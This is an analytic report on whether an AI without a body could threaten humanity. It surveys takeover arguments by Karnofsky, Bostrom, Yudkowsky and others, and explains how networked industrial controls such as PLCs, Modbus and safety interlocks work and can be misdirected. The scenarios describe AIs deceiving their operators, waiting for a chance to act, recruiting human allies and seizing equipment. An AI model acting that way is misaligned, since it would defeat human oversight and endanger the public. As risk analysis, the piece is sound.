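# Does an AI need a physical foothold to be a threat? Networked industry, human help and robots

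## What counts as a physical foothold, and a foothold for what?

Most modern AI systems run in large data centres and affect the world only by sending text, files and commands over a network. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much harm such a system could do. Some think it stays more or less harmless until it controls robots, factories or other physical resources. Others answer that people and machines already take instructions over networks, so an AI with no body could act through them.

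The psychologist Steven Pinker holds the first view. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he writes that without human cooperation an AI bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". It would have to build the processors it runs on, the infrastructure that supplies it and the robotic limbs that connect it to the world, which he thinks would be impossible unless people worked to hand over much of the engineered world. Holden Karnofsky disagrees. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs without bodies could recruit human allies, earn money and operate robots remotely.

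Pinker and Karnofsky disagree less than it seems, since both think an AI would need human help, at least at the start. Pinker doubts that people would give it, while Karnofsky expects AIs to get it through promises, deception or threats. They also have different projects in mind. Pinker's machine has to make its own chips, whereas Karnofsky's AIs begin with rented servers and a few helpers. Much of the argument over whether an AI needs a body is similarly between people answering different questions.

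Whether intelligence itself needs a body is a separate question. It belongs to embodied cognition, a research programme whose members hold that the body shapes thinking or even forms part of it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* explains. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) extends the idea to machines with the hypothesis that generally intelligent agents must have bodies, while Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being could in principle think without ever having had senses. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute, because harm depends on what a system does, and a program that opens the wrong valve can flood a basement whether or not it has a concept of water.

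The question of a foothold is about what AIs could do, and it also gets confused with the question of motive. Pinker spends much of his essay arguing that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, since the human taste for dominance comes from natural selection and intelligence as such has no goals. Karnofsky deliberately sets motive aside and asks only whether AIs would succeed if they attacked. Someone could agree with Pinker about what AIs will want and with Karnofsky about what they could do.

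### Four grades of foothold

A physical foothold is any standing ability to cause effects in the physical world. Whether an AI has a body is a poor measure of that ability. Kevin Kelly, who thinks the most useful AIs will have bodies, allows in The Technium's *The Need For a Body* that such a body could be spread over many machines or be a building. If a building can count as a body, how firmly the AI controls it matters more than its form. Footholds come in four grades, which differ in how much the AI still depends on people.

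The weakest is *influence*, when people or machines act on what the AI puts out, as when a driver turns left because the navigation app shows a left turn. Influence can move many people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, give two examples in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Some language models (AI systems that produce text) planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Another language model accidentally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The parade is good evidence that an AI can reach many people, but poor evidence that it can control them, because a crowd that comes by mistake will not necessarily do what somebody wants next.

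An AI has *access* to equipment when it can send commands that the equipment responds to with no person in between. A program that turns on an office's heating at six each morning has access to the boiler. Engineers call the computers and networks that handle an organisation's data its information technology (IT), and the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment its operational technology (OT). An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as a production line, a water works or a power station. Actuators are the parts that move or switch something, such as valves and motors.

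Access matters more when the AI is an agent, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, than when it is a chatbot that only answers. An agent can send a command, read the result and try again. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, describes companies as shifting towards general-purpose agents that act and pursue goals on their own.

Writers on the subject often skip this grade. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research group on robot safety, write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands", whereas robots act directly. That describes influence fairly, but it leaves out the boiler, which starts at six without anyone touching it. How much of the world's equipment works like the boiler is a factual question, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

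*Possession* is durable control of servers, money, property or robots, which nobody else can simply revoke as they could revoke access. An employee has access to a company card until the company cancels it, but she possesses the savings in her own account. An AI might possess a server that it pays for from an account nobody else can open. It would not need legal title. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay describes a scenario in which human allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, so that the site officially belongs to a human and the authorities find it hard to see what is happening there.

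Robots can make the two grades, access and possession, hard to tell apart. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND, the American research institute, raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Such an update would give an AI access at once, but possession would depend on how easily the owners could switch the robots off or restore the old software.

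The last grade is *self-sufficiency*, where the AI needs no people. No current AI system is close to this, since power stations, chip factories and repairs all depend on human labour. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, describes a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep copying itself if every human suddenly died.

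Real cases will not always fit neatly into one grade. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work exactly as it directs. Strictly, this is influence, because any of the workers could take the earpiece out, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, does not think people would put up with it. But if the workers kept their earpieces in, the AI would have most of what robots could give it. The number and reliability of the helpers therefore matter as well as the grade.

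### Four grades of threat

"Threat" is just as vague a word. The least severe kind is *local harm*, meaning deaths, injuries or damage in one place or a few. The next is *national or global catastrophe*, in which a country or the whole world suffers mass death or the collapse of basic services, but people survive and keep the power to rebuild. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive. *Extinction* means that no humans survive.

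Arguments that sound general often apply to only one of these. Pinker mentions an AI with the goal of maintaining the water level behind a dam, which might flood a town in pursuit of it. He dismisses the story, arguing that people able to build such a powerful machine would hardly give it control without testing how it works. That may be right, but the argument relies on engineers' caution rather than the machine's lack of a body, since an AI that controlled the dam's gates would need no other body to flood the town. His brain in a vat answers a different fear, that an AI will go on to take over the world.

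There is a wide gap between catastrophe and extinction. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer described how he and two colleagues tried to work out ways for an AI to kill everyone. They judged that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They did not rule out extinction, however. They thought a combination of engineered pathogens might come close to causing it, and that a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

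Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of key physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and be able to carry on once people were gone. The last three are footholds, ranging from influence to self-sufficiency, so on this account extinction requires nearly the full range at once. The list offers no reassurance about lesser harms, because the team deliberately left global catastrophe and the collapse of society out of its question.

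It is harder to say what physical foothold a takeover requires. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical work, but an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would bring itself down too. AI Impacts, a research group, likewise calls killing everyone at that stage suicide for the AI. It admits that this argument works only for an AI with long-term goals, which give it a reason to stay alive. An AI without such goals might not care whether it survived, just as people sometimes commit murder-suicide.

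In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory objects to Vermeer's team that an AI would be in no hurry once humans had lost control, since they would probably not regain it. If that is right, an AI may need a much smaller foothold to reach the point where people can no longer stop it than to kill everyone. It could reach that point with rented servers and willing helpers, and build the rest at leisure. But a long wait would also give people time to notice and resist, and saying that humans have lost control assumes that they would fail.

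Set against each other, the two scales give sixteen questions.

| | Local harm | National or global catastrophe | Takeover | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Influence** | Could an AI's advice or persuasion get someone hurt? | Could enough helpers, each doing a small part, cause a disaster? | Could AI systems rule through people who obey them? | Could people carry out a plan that kills them all? |
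| **Access** | Could commands sent over a network wreck a machine or injure its operators? | Could they disable many sites at once, and for long enough? | Could an AI keep hold of equipment whose owners want it back? | Does any existing equipment have the power to kill everyone? |
| **Possession** | What could an AI do with one robot or one workshop of its own? | Could money, servers and a laboratory add up to a weapon? | Could an AI's property grow beyond what governments can seize? | Could an AI reach the survivors who hide? |
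| **Self-sufficiency** | Does independence from people add anything here? | Would an AI that needs nobody have less reason to hold back? | Can a takeover last without it? | Must an AI have it before it kills everyone? |

Answering one of these questions seldom settles the next. When a hacker wrecks a pump, we learn something about access and local harm but very little about takeover. Similarly, proof that no AI could run a chip factory would affect the answer in the bottom row but not the one in the second row.

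### A tool in someone's hands, or an AI acting on its own

Whether an AI needs a physical foothold of its own also depends on who is acting. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* lists malicious use and the loss of human control over autonomous systems as separate dangers. A criminal who uses an AI as a tool already has hands, a bank account and a car, so the AI only has to add skill or speed. An AI that acts on its own aims has to get access to all of these some other way.

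An AI has "its own aims" if nobody responsible for it wanted the end it pursues or a step it takes towards that end. It need not be malicious or conscious. The AI at Pinker's dam would qualify, although a person gave it its goal. The language model in the Halloween parade case would not, because it was not trying to draw a crowd. A system can therefore have physical effects without having aims of its own.

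Most of the evidence on industrial systems concerns attacks that people carried out or directed. Human attackers have done the damage on record, some people now use AI as a tool in such work, and in tests of AI systems a person usually picks the target and tells the AI to attack it. Part of this evidence applies to an AI acting alone, because a pump responds to a valid command the same way whoever sent it. An attack by humans is therefore good evidence of what a command can do.

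It is weaker evidence that an AI could manage the rest of the operation. A human team can visit the plant, buy the same model of controller to practise on, or bribe an employee. An AI would need substitutes for all of these, and it might also have to hide its work from the people who run its servers. But it could run many copies of itself at once, so it might succeed where a human team failed.

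## Why might an AI on a network need no body?

There are two main arguments that an AI could overpower humanity from inside a computer. The older one relies on the AI being vastly cleverer than any human. The newer one only requires it to be about as able as a good office worker, provided there are enough copies. An objection to the older argument may therefore not apply to the newer one.

### From superintelligence to numbers

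Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of the older argument in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* cites the chapter as an outline of how an AI apocalypse might unfold. In it, Yudkowsky asked how likely it was that AI would reach the level of human genius and then stop.

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly quotes a typical scenario of this kind in order to argue against it. An AI smarter than any human takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. A few hours later it has learned to design artificial proteins, and it emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make peptides, which are short chains of the chemicals that make up proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the peptides. Once mixed, they assemble themselves into a microscopic machine that can build better machines. The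 AI needs no body because the laboratories and the courier do the physical work, though the scenario leaves out who receives the parcel and mixes the peptides.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). As Nicholas Agar summarises it in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, AIs will become able to improve their own minds, repeated improvements will set off an intelligence explosion, and the resulting superintelligence could drive humanity extinct. Holden Karnofsky, recapping the argument in Cold Takes, lists the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom's AI would have. It could do its own AI research, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich, out-plan its opponents and invent weapons that are cheap to build but strong enough to beat armies. An AI could start on all of these through a computer, without a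 body.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also assume a superintelligent AI in their 2025 book, but on the If Anyone Builds It website, much of their case for harm without a body relies on what ordinary humans can do. They point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison, and that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker does from a computer. They need superintelligence for their bolder claim that an AI might manage without any robots if it had a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

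Some people who fear superintelligence think robots could matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an AI that hacks into future robots to gain "its own physical foothold" and then uses them to spread engineered diseases. The same passage adds that other plans could be faster and rely less on robotics.

The newer argument also has forerunners. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016) describes an AI of only human ability that gets internet access, hacks millions of computers and runs copies of itself on them. It earns a billion dollars online and anonymously hires thousands of people to make or buy robots and laboratories, but it has become superhuman by the time it can kill everyone. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* also sets out, and then criticizes, the claim that a set of superhuman AIs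 with bad goals could take control of the future.

In a 2022 essay, Karnofsky agrees that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but thinks AIs with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

### Karnofsky's argument, step by step

Karnofsky doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer.
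2. Such an AI costs far more to train than to run, so its makers could reuse the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies work together against humanity.
4. They can recruit human allies, make money and obtain premises where nobody can shut them down.
5. A population of that size, with human skills and a secure base, could gather enough weapons, robots or control over other people's computers to overpower everyone else.

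The number of copies comes from a simple division. Computer scientists measure computing work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the AI could therefore run 300 million copies for a year. If the training took a year, the same machines could run all of those copies at once. Karnofsky estimates that several hundred million copies would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one and equal roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He expects the number of copies to grow, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more AIs on it.

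Both inputs come from "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra's framework for forecasting when AI would transform the world. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the framework's central estimate. His figure for training is about ten times its central estimate of the computing power available in 2036. He says the framework's central assumptions would give even more copies, but further in the future.

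The result is only as reliable as the ratio between those two numbers. If a copy needed ten times as much computing power to match a human worker, there would be 30 million copies, and if it needed a hundred times as much, 3 million. An AI that works through a problem at length uses more computing power than one that answers at once, so the ratio could easily be off by that much. Karnofsky also warns that the framework is simplified because it treats the AI as one system that comes out of one huge training run. His figure of 300 million, from 2022, illustrates how large the number might be. Still, even 3 million copies working tirelessly as hackers and fund managers would be a serious problem if they agreed on a goal.

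### The people on another planet

Karnofsky defends the general idea by imagining a huge and fast-growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so we should also worry about a large set of AIs without bodies. The humans' bodies would be no use to them here, so if we would still be afraid of them, lacking a body on Earth is not enough to make someone harmless.

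That much seems right, but the comparison gives the attackers two advantages that AIs would not have. People on another planet would have their own food and power, which we couldn't reach to turn off, whereas AIs would run on our servers and electricity. The people could also test a weapon in their own laboratories before telling a helper on Earth how to build it, while AIs would need every physical test done here, where we might notice. The comparison also assumes that the attackers all want the same thing, and whether AIs would is disputed.

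### What would so many workers do?

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people create most of the AIs because putting them to work is profitable. It may be less profitable than he expects. A trading firm that took on a million analysts at once would have to decide what each should do, whom each should report to and how to keep them from duplicating one another's work. Ideas also have to become products before they earn much, which can require prototypes, factory time, safety trials and official approval. Adding office workers doesn't speed up any of these steps much.

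Decent replies to this are that AIs could manage other AIs, that research divides into separate tasks more easily than most work, and that companies would probably have had years of practice with weaker systems. A better reply, from Karnofsky, is that the danger doesn't depend on the huge number. He also considers a world in which people deliberately keep human-level AI to a tiny share of the available computers. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as full of dry tinder, waiting for sparks. A single AI in that world could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few helpers and start making money to rent more servers. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers to run a trading business.

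If that reply works, the copy estimate matters less than it seems, and much more depends on whether a single AI could break into systems, earn money and stay hidden. In such a world the AI would have few rivals for server space, so Karnofsky thinks moving slowly could in many ways be more dangerous.

### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes without argument that the AIs would coordinate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. He says almost nothing about how they would coordinate, except in a footnote suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

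Hundreds of millions of AIs would find it easier to send messages than to coordinate. They would need an up-to-date picture of the world, a plan, and ways to divide the work and settle disagreements, and they would have to hide all of it from the companies that ran them. An AI could do any remote job and still be unable to coordinate like this, just as most people who can do a remote job could not run a war.

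The best reply is that copies of one AI would start with an advantage over any human conspiracy. They would have the same abilities and, quite possibly, the same goals, so they would have less to negotiate and each could guess what the others would do. Cooperation is easy if they share a goal they can achieve together, such as more paintings in the world, but if each copy wants control for itself, they are rivals.

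The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario don't have to coordinate all the time. He compares them to a population before a revolution, in which most people avoid isolated, doomed attacks on the government until they see a real chance of winning. This would take much less communication than running a secret army. But the AIs would all have to recognise the right moment, and those that moved too early would get caught and alert people to the danger. Karnofsky expects a few such incidents but doubts they would make the world stop using AI.

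Timothy B. Lee expects AIs to compete with each other. In a 2023 article for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he predicted a pluralistic economy not very different from today's, with no single AI in charge. Karnofsky replies to such objections that a balance of power is no help if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to join forces. That is true, but his critics doubt that the AIs would be willing to.

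Many AI systems can also do harm together without planning to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AIs which share a model or data can make the same error, and that the organisations relying on them can then pass the failure on. A million AIs might crash a payment system by making the same mistake, but it's hard to see how they could take over the world without planning to. So the coordination objection has less force against a catastrophe than against a takeover.

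### Allies and a safe place

Karnofsky accepts that if everybody realised the AIs were hostile, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers were. His AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build military equipment. They might get one through human allies or a deal with a government. They might also exploit security holes in a company's servers, so that they appeared to be working for the company while using its machines for themselves. He thinks that once the headquarters had enough weapons, people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

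A headquarters with factories is a physical foothold of the third of the four grades, possession. Karnofsky therefore claims only that an AI could start without a foothold and acquire one over the network, not that it could take over the world without ever having one.

Lee has long doubted that an AI could find the necessary allies. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises an article of that year in which he argued that relationships matter more than intelligence for gaining power. He noted that scientists and chess prodigies do not run societies, and that a plan to take over the world would need the cooperation of thousands of people. In the discussion under his Understanding AI article, he added that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and can meet face to face, while an AI starts with no friends and can't meet anyone.

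In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who helped to write the AI 2027 forecast, replied that there is no reason evolution on the African savannah would have made humans as good as possible at tasks like these. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability has never depended on biology alone, because people get better by mastering tools, including AI. That is a good answer for a trained team with its own AI, but someone who gets an unexpected email from a conspiring AI may have neither the training nor the tools.

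People who help an AI need not knowingly act against their own interests. Some may only want the fee, and others may help out of affection. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that when OpenAI switched off a chatbot model called GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. The episode shows that people can become attached to an AI, though complaining to a company on its behalf is a much smaller step than committing a crime for it.

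### Knowledge that takes time

Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In The Technium, he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking very hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody has to check them against real cells, which take time to grow. In The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he adds that the scientists who succeed are often those who persist with an experiment until it works.

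Lee made a similar point in 2014, when he argued that an English speaker locked in a room with stacks of books about Chinese would never become fluent, because so much of what we need to know isn't written down. Language models have since become fluent in Chinese largely from text, which weakens the example. His later example of a rocket is better. In the Understanding AI discussion, he grants that a million AIs thinking at a hundred times human speed would design a rocket much faster than people could, but someone would still have to build and test it. A simulation relies on simplifying assumptions that only a physical test can check, and a supplier may have sent a part that doesn't match its specification.

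He also thinks that much useful knowledge is scattered in small pieces around organisations, and that some of it is tacit, meaning that the people who have it couldn't put it into words. An AI could ask them questions, but not much faster than a human could, and a company whose employees kept getting oddly specific questions from a stranger might tell them to stop answering. (One reader wondered whether large organisations that fall for phishing emails would really be so alert.)

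In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give a case where the physical world did set the pace. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of road testing.

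One of Lee's readers answered that engineers design skyscrapers using models based on a great deal of past experience, rather than by putting up prototypes and watching them collapse, and they usually get even a new design right the first time. An AI could use the records of that experience too. A hostile AI could still run tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it. With millions of copies, it could run many tests at once.

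The last point is weaker than it looks, because running experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them. A cell culture that takes a week still takes a week, even if a million AIs are waiting for the result. Running a million experiments at once also takes a million sets of equipment, and an AI that had those would already have a physical foothold.

Kelly's objection seriously undermines a story in which an AI invents molecular machines within days. It is weaker against Karnofsky, whose AIs can wait, and it applies mainly to inventing things. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the no-body objection by noting that some mental tasks need no body but are still very useful in the physical world. Stealing money and breaking into a computer are tasks of this kind. An AI opening an existing valve would not have to wait for results as it would when designing a new weapon,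 although the details of a particular plant may be the sort of scattered knowledge that Lee has in mind.

### Intelligence and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate.

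Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI becomes dangerous in two steps. Its growing capabilities give it more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think they can't prevent a capable AI from becoming powerful, so they try to make sure it will be well-meaning. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AIs from gaining power. They recommend ordinary engineering methods, such as giving each system only the permissions its task requires, monitoring what it does, and making equipment default to a safe state when something goes wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

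This is a problem for Bostrom's argument that a good enough mind can be expected to find its way to power. It's much less of a problem for Karnofsky, who says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what people will hand over to AIs. He expects people to let AIs run more and more because it is profitable, perhaps including cars, robots and military drones. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same temptation but predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

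That may work for AIs that are merely unreliable. But the AIs Karnofsky describes mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity, so their owners would have strong commercial reasons to trust them with more. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and Karnofsky thinks AIs that already operated drones and other military equipment could fairly easily defend a piece of territory.

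Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what an AI is allowed to do from what it can actually cause, since a system may have more technical access than anybody meant to give it. They also argue that a specialised system with an important job might have serious effects without beating humans at every mental task. But they don't think this shows that current or moderately capable AIs could cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. Anybody who claims that would have to explain how it would happen, including how the AI would get past the safeguards and why people could not recover.

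### The channels

An AI without a body would still need some way to affect the physical world, and versions of the argument differ on what that would be. The AI might send commands to industrial equipment that is already on a network, such as the pumps of a water works or the machines on a production line. It might get people to act for it by paying, tricking or threatening them, and buy goods and laboratory work from businesses that take orders online. Or it might use robots that it had hacked or that their owners had put under its control. Sienicki and Sienicki cite experiments from 2023 in which language models chose software tools and used the results, though they note that these don't show that an AI could operate critical infrastructure reliably.

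## What can software make a factory or utility do?

Networked industrial equipment has the fewest people in the way of any channel open to an AI without a body. What an AI could do with the equipment depends on how it works, and the basic design is much the same in a brewery, a power station and a sewage works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes that design in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. A single water tank can illustrate most of it.

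### The control loop

Suppose a tank holds 10 cubic metres (m³) and its operators want to keep it half full. The town draws 1 m³ a minute from it, and a valve on the inlet can let in anything up to 2 m³ a minute. A control loop keeps the level steady:

1. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and motors.
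2. The PLC compares the reading with the set point, which is the level the operators have asked for.
3. If the level is too low, the PLC signals the actuator, in this case a motor, to open the inlet valve further. If the level is too high, the motor closes the valve a little.
4. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop starts over.

A PLC typically does this many times a second, although some loops NIST describes take minutes. No person approves each movement of the valve, and in some processes people would be too slow to do so. Software already moves a great deal of machinery on its own, and anyone who can change the program or the set point can move it too.

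One loop can also choose the set point for another. A loop that maintains a town's water pressure might choose the set point for the tank, so changing one number could move several machines.

Some systems have no direct link between sensor and actuator. In one of NIST's examples, a sensor reports that a room full of servers is too hot, and someone in a control centre turns on more air conditioning. An AI that took over such a system could only mislead the person watching it, which is influence rather than the access it would have at the tank, where the sensor and actuator are linked.

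### Screens, supervisors and layers

Staff watch the process on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), and can change the set point from there. Engineers change the PLC's program from an engineering workstation, a computer with software for writing and loading controller code. An intruder at the operator screen could raise the set point from 5 m³ to 6. The program might reject anything above 8, but from the engineering workstation she could remove that limit.

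Some controllers also have a key switch. NIST advises plants to leave it in the "Run" position except when an engineer is programming the controller, so that rewriting the program requires someone to turn the key at the cabinet.

A supervisory system sits above the individual controllers. One type, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, collects readings from scattered sites, such as pumping stations or stretches of pipeline, and sends commands back. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre collects data at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new set points. Another example is a railway, where the system can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. A distributed control system (DCS) does a similar job inside one site, such as a refinery.

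Cutting the link to the control centre doesn't necessarily stop the machinery. Controllers at the remote site run the local process, and NIST notes that many field devices can act without instructions from the centre. The pumps might keep running while the staff were unable to monitor them.

Engineers often arrange all this equipment in layers, using a scheme known as the Purdue model.

| Level | What is there | At the water works |
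|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Store of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing |

NIST recommends firewalls that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so a computer in the billing office can't send anything directly to the PLC. Someone with a stolen office password would still have to work down through the levels. Some plants also install a one-way gateway, which lets data out and nothing back in. An AI on the office side could not send a command through it and would need another route, such as a contractor's laptop.

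Real plants often depart from the model. IBM's *Do you show up on Shodan?* describes how a PLC that was once on an isolated network can become reachable through a cellular modem or a supplier's remote-access connection, without any change to the PLC itself. Such connections are useful because sending an engineer to every remote pumping station is expensive. Finding out how many controllers are reachable this way requires measurement.

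### Why a controller accepts a stranger's command

Many older controllers can't check who sent a command. Modbus, a decades-old set of rules for messages between industrial machines, lets one machine read or change numbers stored in another, which may represent a tank's level or a valve's position. Its designers assumed that every machine on the network belonged there. According to IBM, a controller using traditional Modbus therefore can't distinguish the plant's own workstation from an outsider's computer and may carry out a valid command from either.

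The reports sent back to staff have the same weakness. According to NIST, most industrial protocols don't check whether someone has altered a message in transit. An altered message could make the operator's screen show a half-full tank when the tank is overflowing.

Secure versions of common protocols have existed since the early 2000s. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American infrastructure, interviewed operators in five industries to find out why the secure versions are so rarely used. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component could cost as much as the component originally had. Certain messages that protect electrical equipment must arrive within 3 milliseconds, and operators feared that old processors would take too long to add a digital signature. They also worried that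 a signature's certificate might expire and cause equipment to discard a critical safety message.

A water company that has had many equipment failures but never an intruder may reasonably fear an expired certificate more than an attack. Insecure equipment therefore stays in service for a long time. NIST puts the typical life of operational technology components at 10 to 15 years, and IBM says a working controller may last 20 or more.

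A more ambitious remedy is "zero trust", which means checking each request instead of trusting everything already inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published jointly with other US government departments, applies the idea to industrial systems. But NIST's earlier guide warns that some PLCs and operator screens can't support the necessary technology, so many plants will still rely mainly on the barriers around the controller.

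### What stops the tank from overflowing?

Suppose a false command forces the inlet valve fully open and the PLC no longer corrects it. Water comes in at 2 m³ a minute and leaves at 1 m³ a minute, so the tank gains 1 m³ a minute. It was half full, with room for another 5 m³:

(10 − 5) ÷ (2 − 1) = 5 minutes until it overflows

Now add a float switch at 90 percent of the tank's capacity, or 9 m³. When the water lifts the float to that height, the switch breaks the electrical circuit that holds the inlet valve open, and a spring closes the valve:

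(9 − 5) ÷ (2 − 1) = 4 minutes until the inflow stops

The valve will stay shut even if the PLC keeps sending the command to open. The switch is hard-wired, meaning its wire runs to the valve without passing through a computer, so no message can override it. It also doesn't rely on the level sensor, so a false reading won't affect it.

A safety system is a separate device or controller that brings a process to a safe state whatever the main controller commands, and the float switch is a very simple example. Refineries and chemical plants use more elaborate ones, with their own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers traditionally kept these apart from the main controls. Some newer designs connect or combine the two so that the safety system can share information with the rest of the plant, but NIST warns that a sophisticated attacker might then gain access to both. A safety controller that runs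 on software can also be reprogrammed, which isn't possible with a float switch, although a float can stick.

Other protections need no electricity. A relief valve on a pressurised vessel stays closed until the pressure inside pushes it open. Similarly, an open water tank can have an overflow pipe. If the pipe can carry away at least 1 m³ a minute, water won't spill over the rim even if the inlet stays open all night.

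People can also take over by hand. An operator at the tank could close the inlet manually, but she would have only five minutes before it overflowed. If she were 20 minutes away, 15 m³ would spill before she arrived. NIST notes that manual controls may require someone to travel and that people may react more slowly than machines. Manual operation is often better for recovering from an attack than for preventing the damage. According to IBM, after attackers made the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow in 2024, officials shut down the affected system and switched to manual operation. That works for one small town, but one operator can't run fifty tanks by hand at the same time.

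Safety devices also protect only against the failures their designers had in mind. If a false command shuts the inlet instead of opening it, the tank will empty in five minutes and the float switch at the top will do nothing. A second switch near the bottom could stop the outlet pump before it ran dry and was damaged, but the town would still have no water.

The safe state of much industrial equipment is "off". Shutting down protects well against explosions and burst pipes, but an attacker who only wants to interrupt a service may be able to do so by triggering the safety system.

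### Can a networked factory make something new?

Someone who controls a factory's network can make only what its equipment allows. Misdirecting a process is much easier than using it to make something new. Commands to a water works can move water, hold it back or put the wrong amount of chemicals in it, but they can't produce a circuit board because the works has no equipment for making one.

In most plants, the pipes, moulds and furnaces determine what can be made, and the software only selects among the possibilities. A bottling plant might fill bottles with the wrong drink, or even with cleaning fluid, since both are already on the premises, but it could not turn them into medicine.

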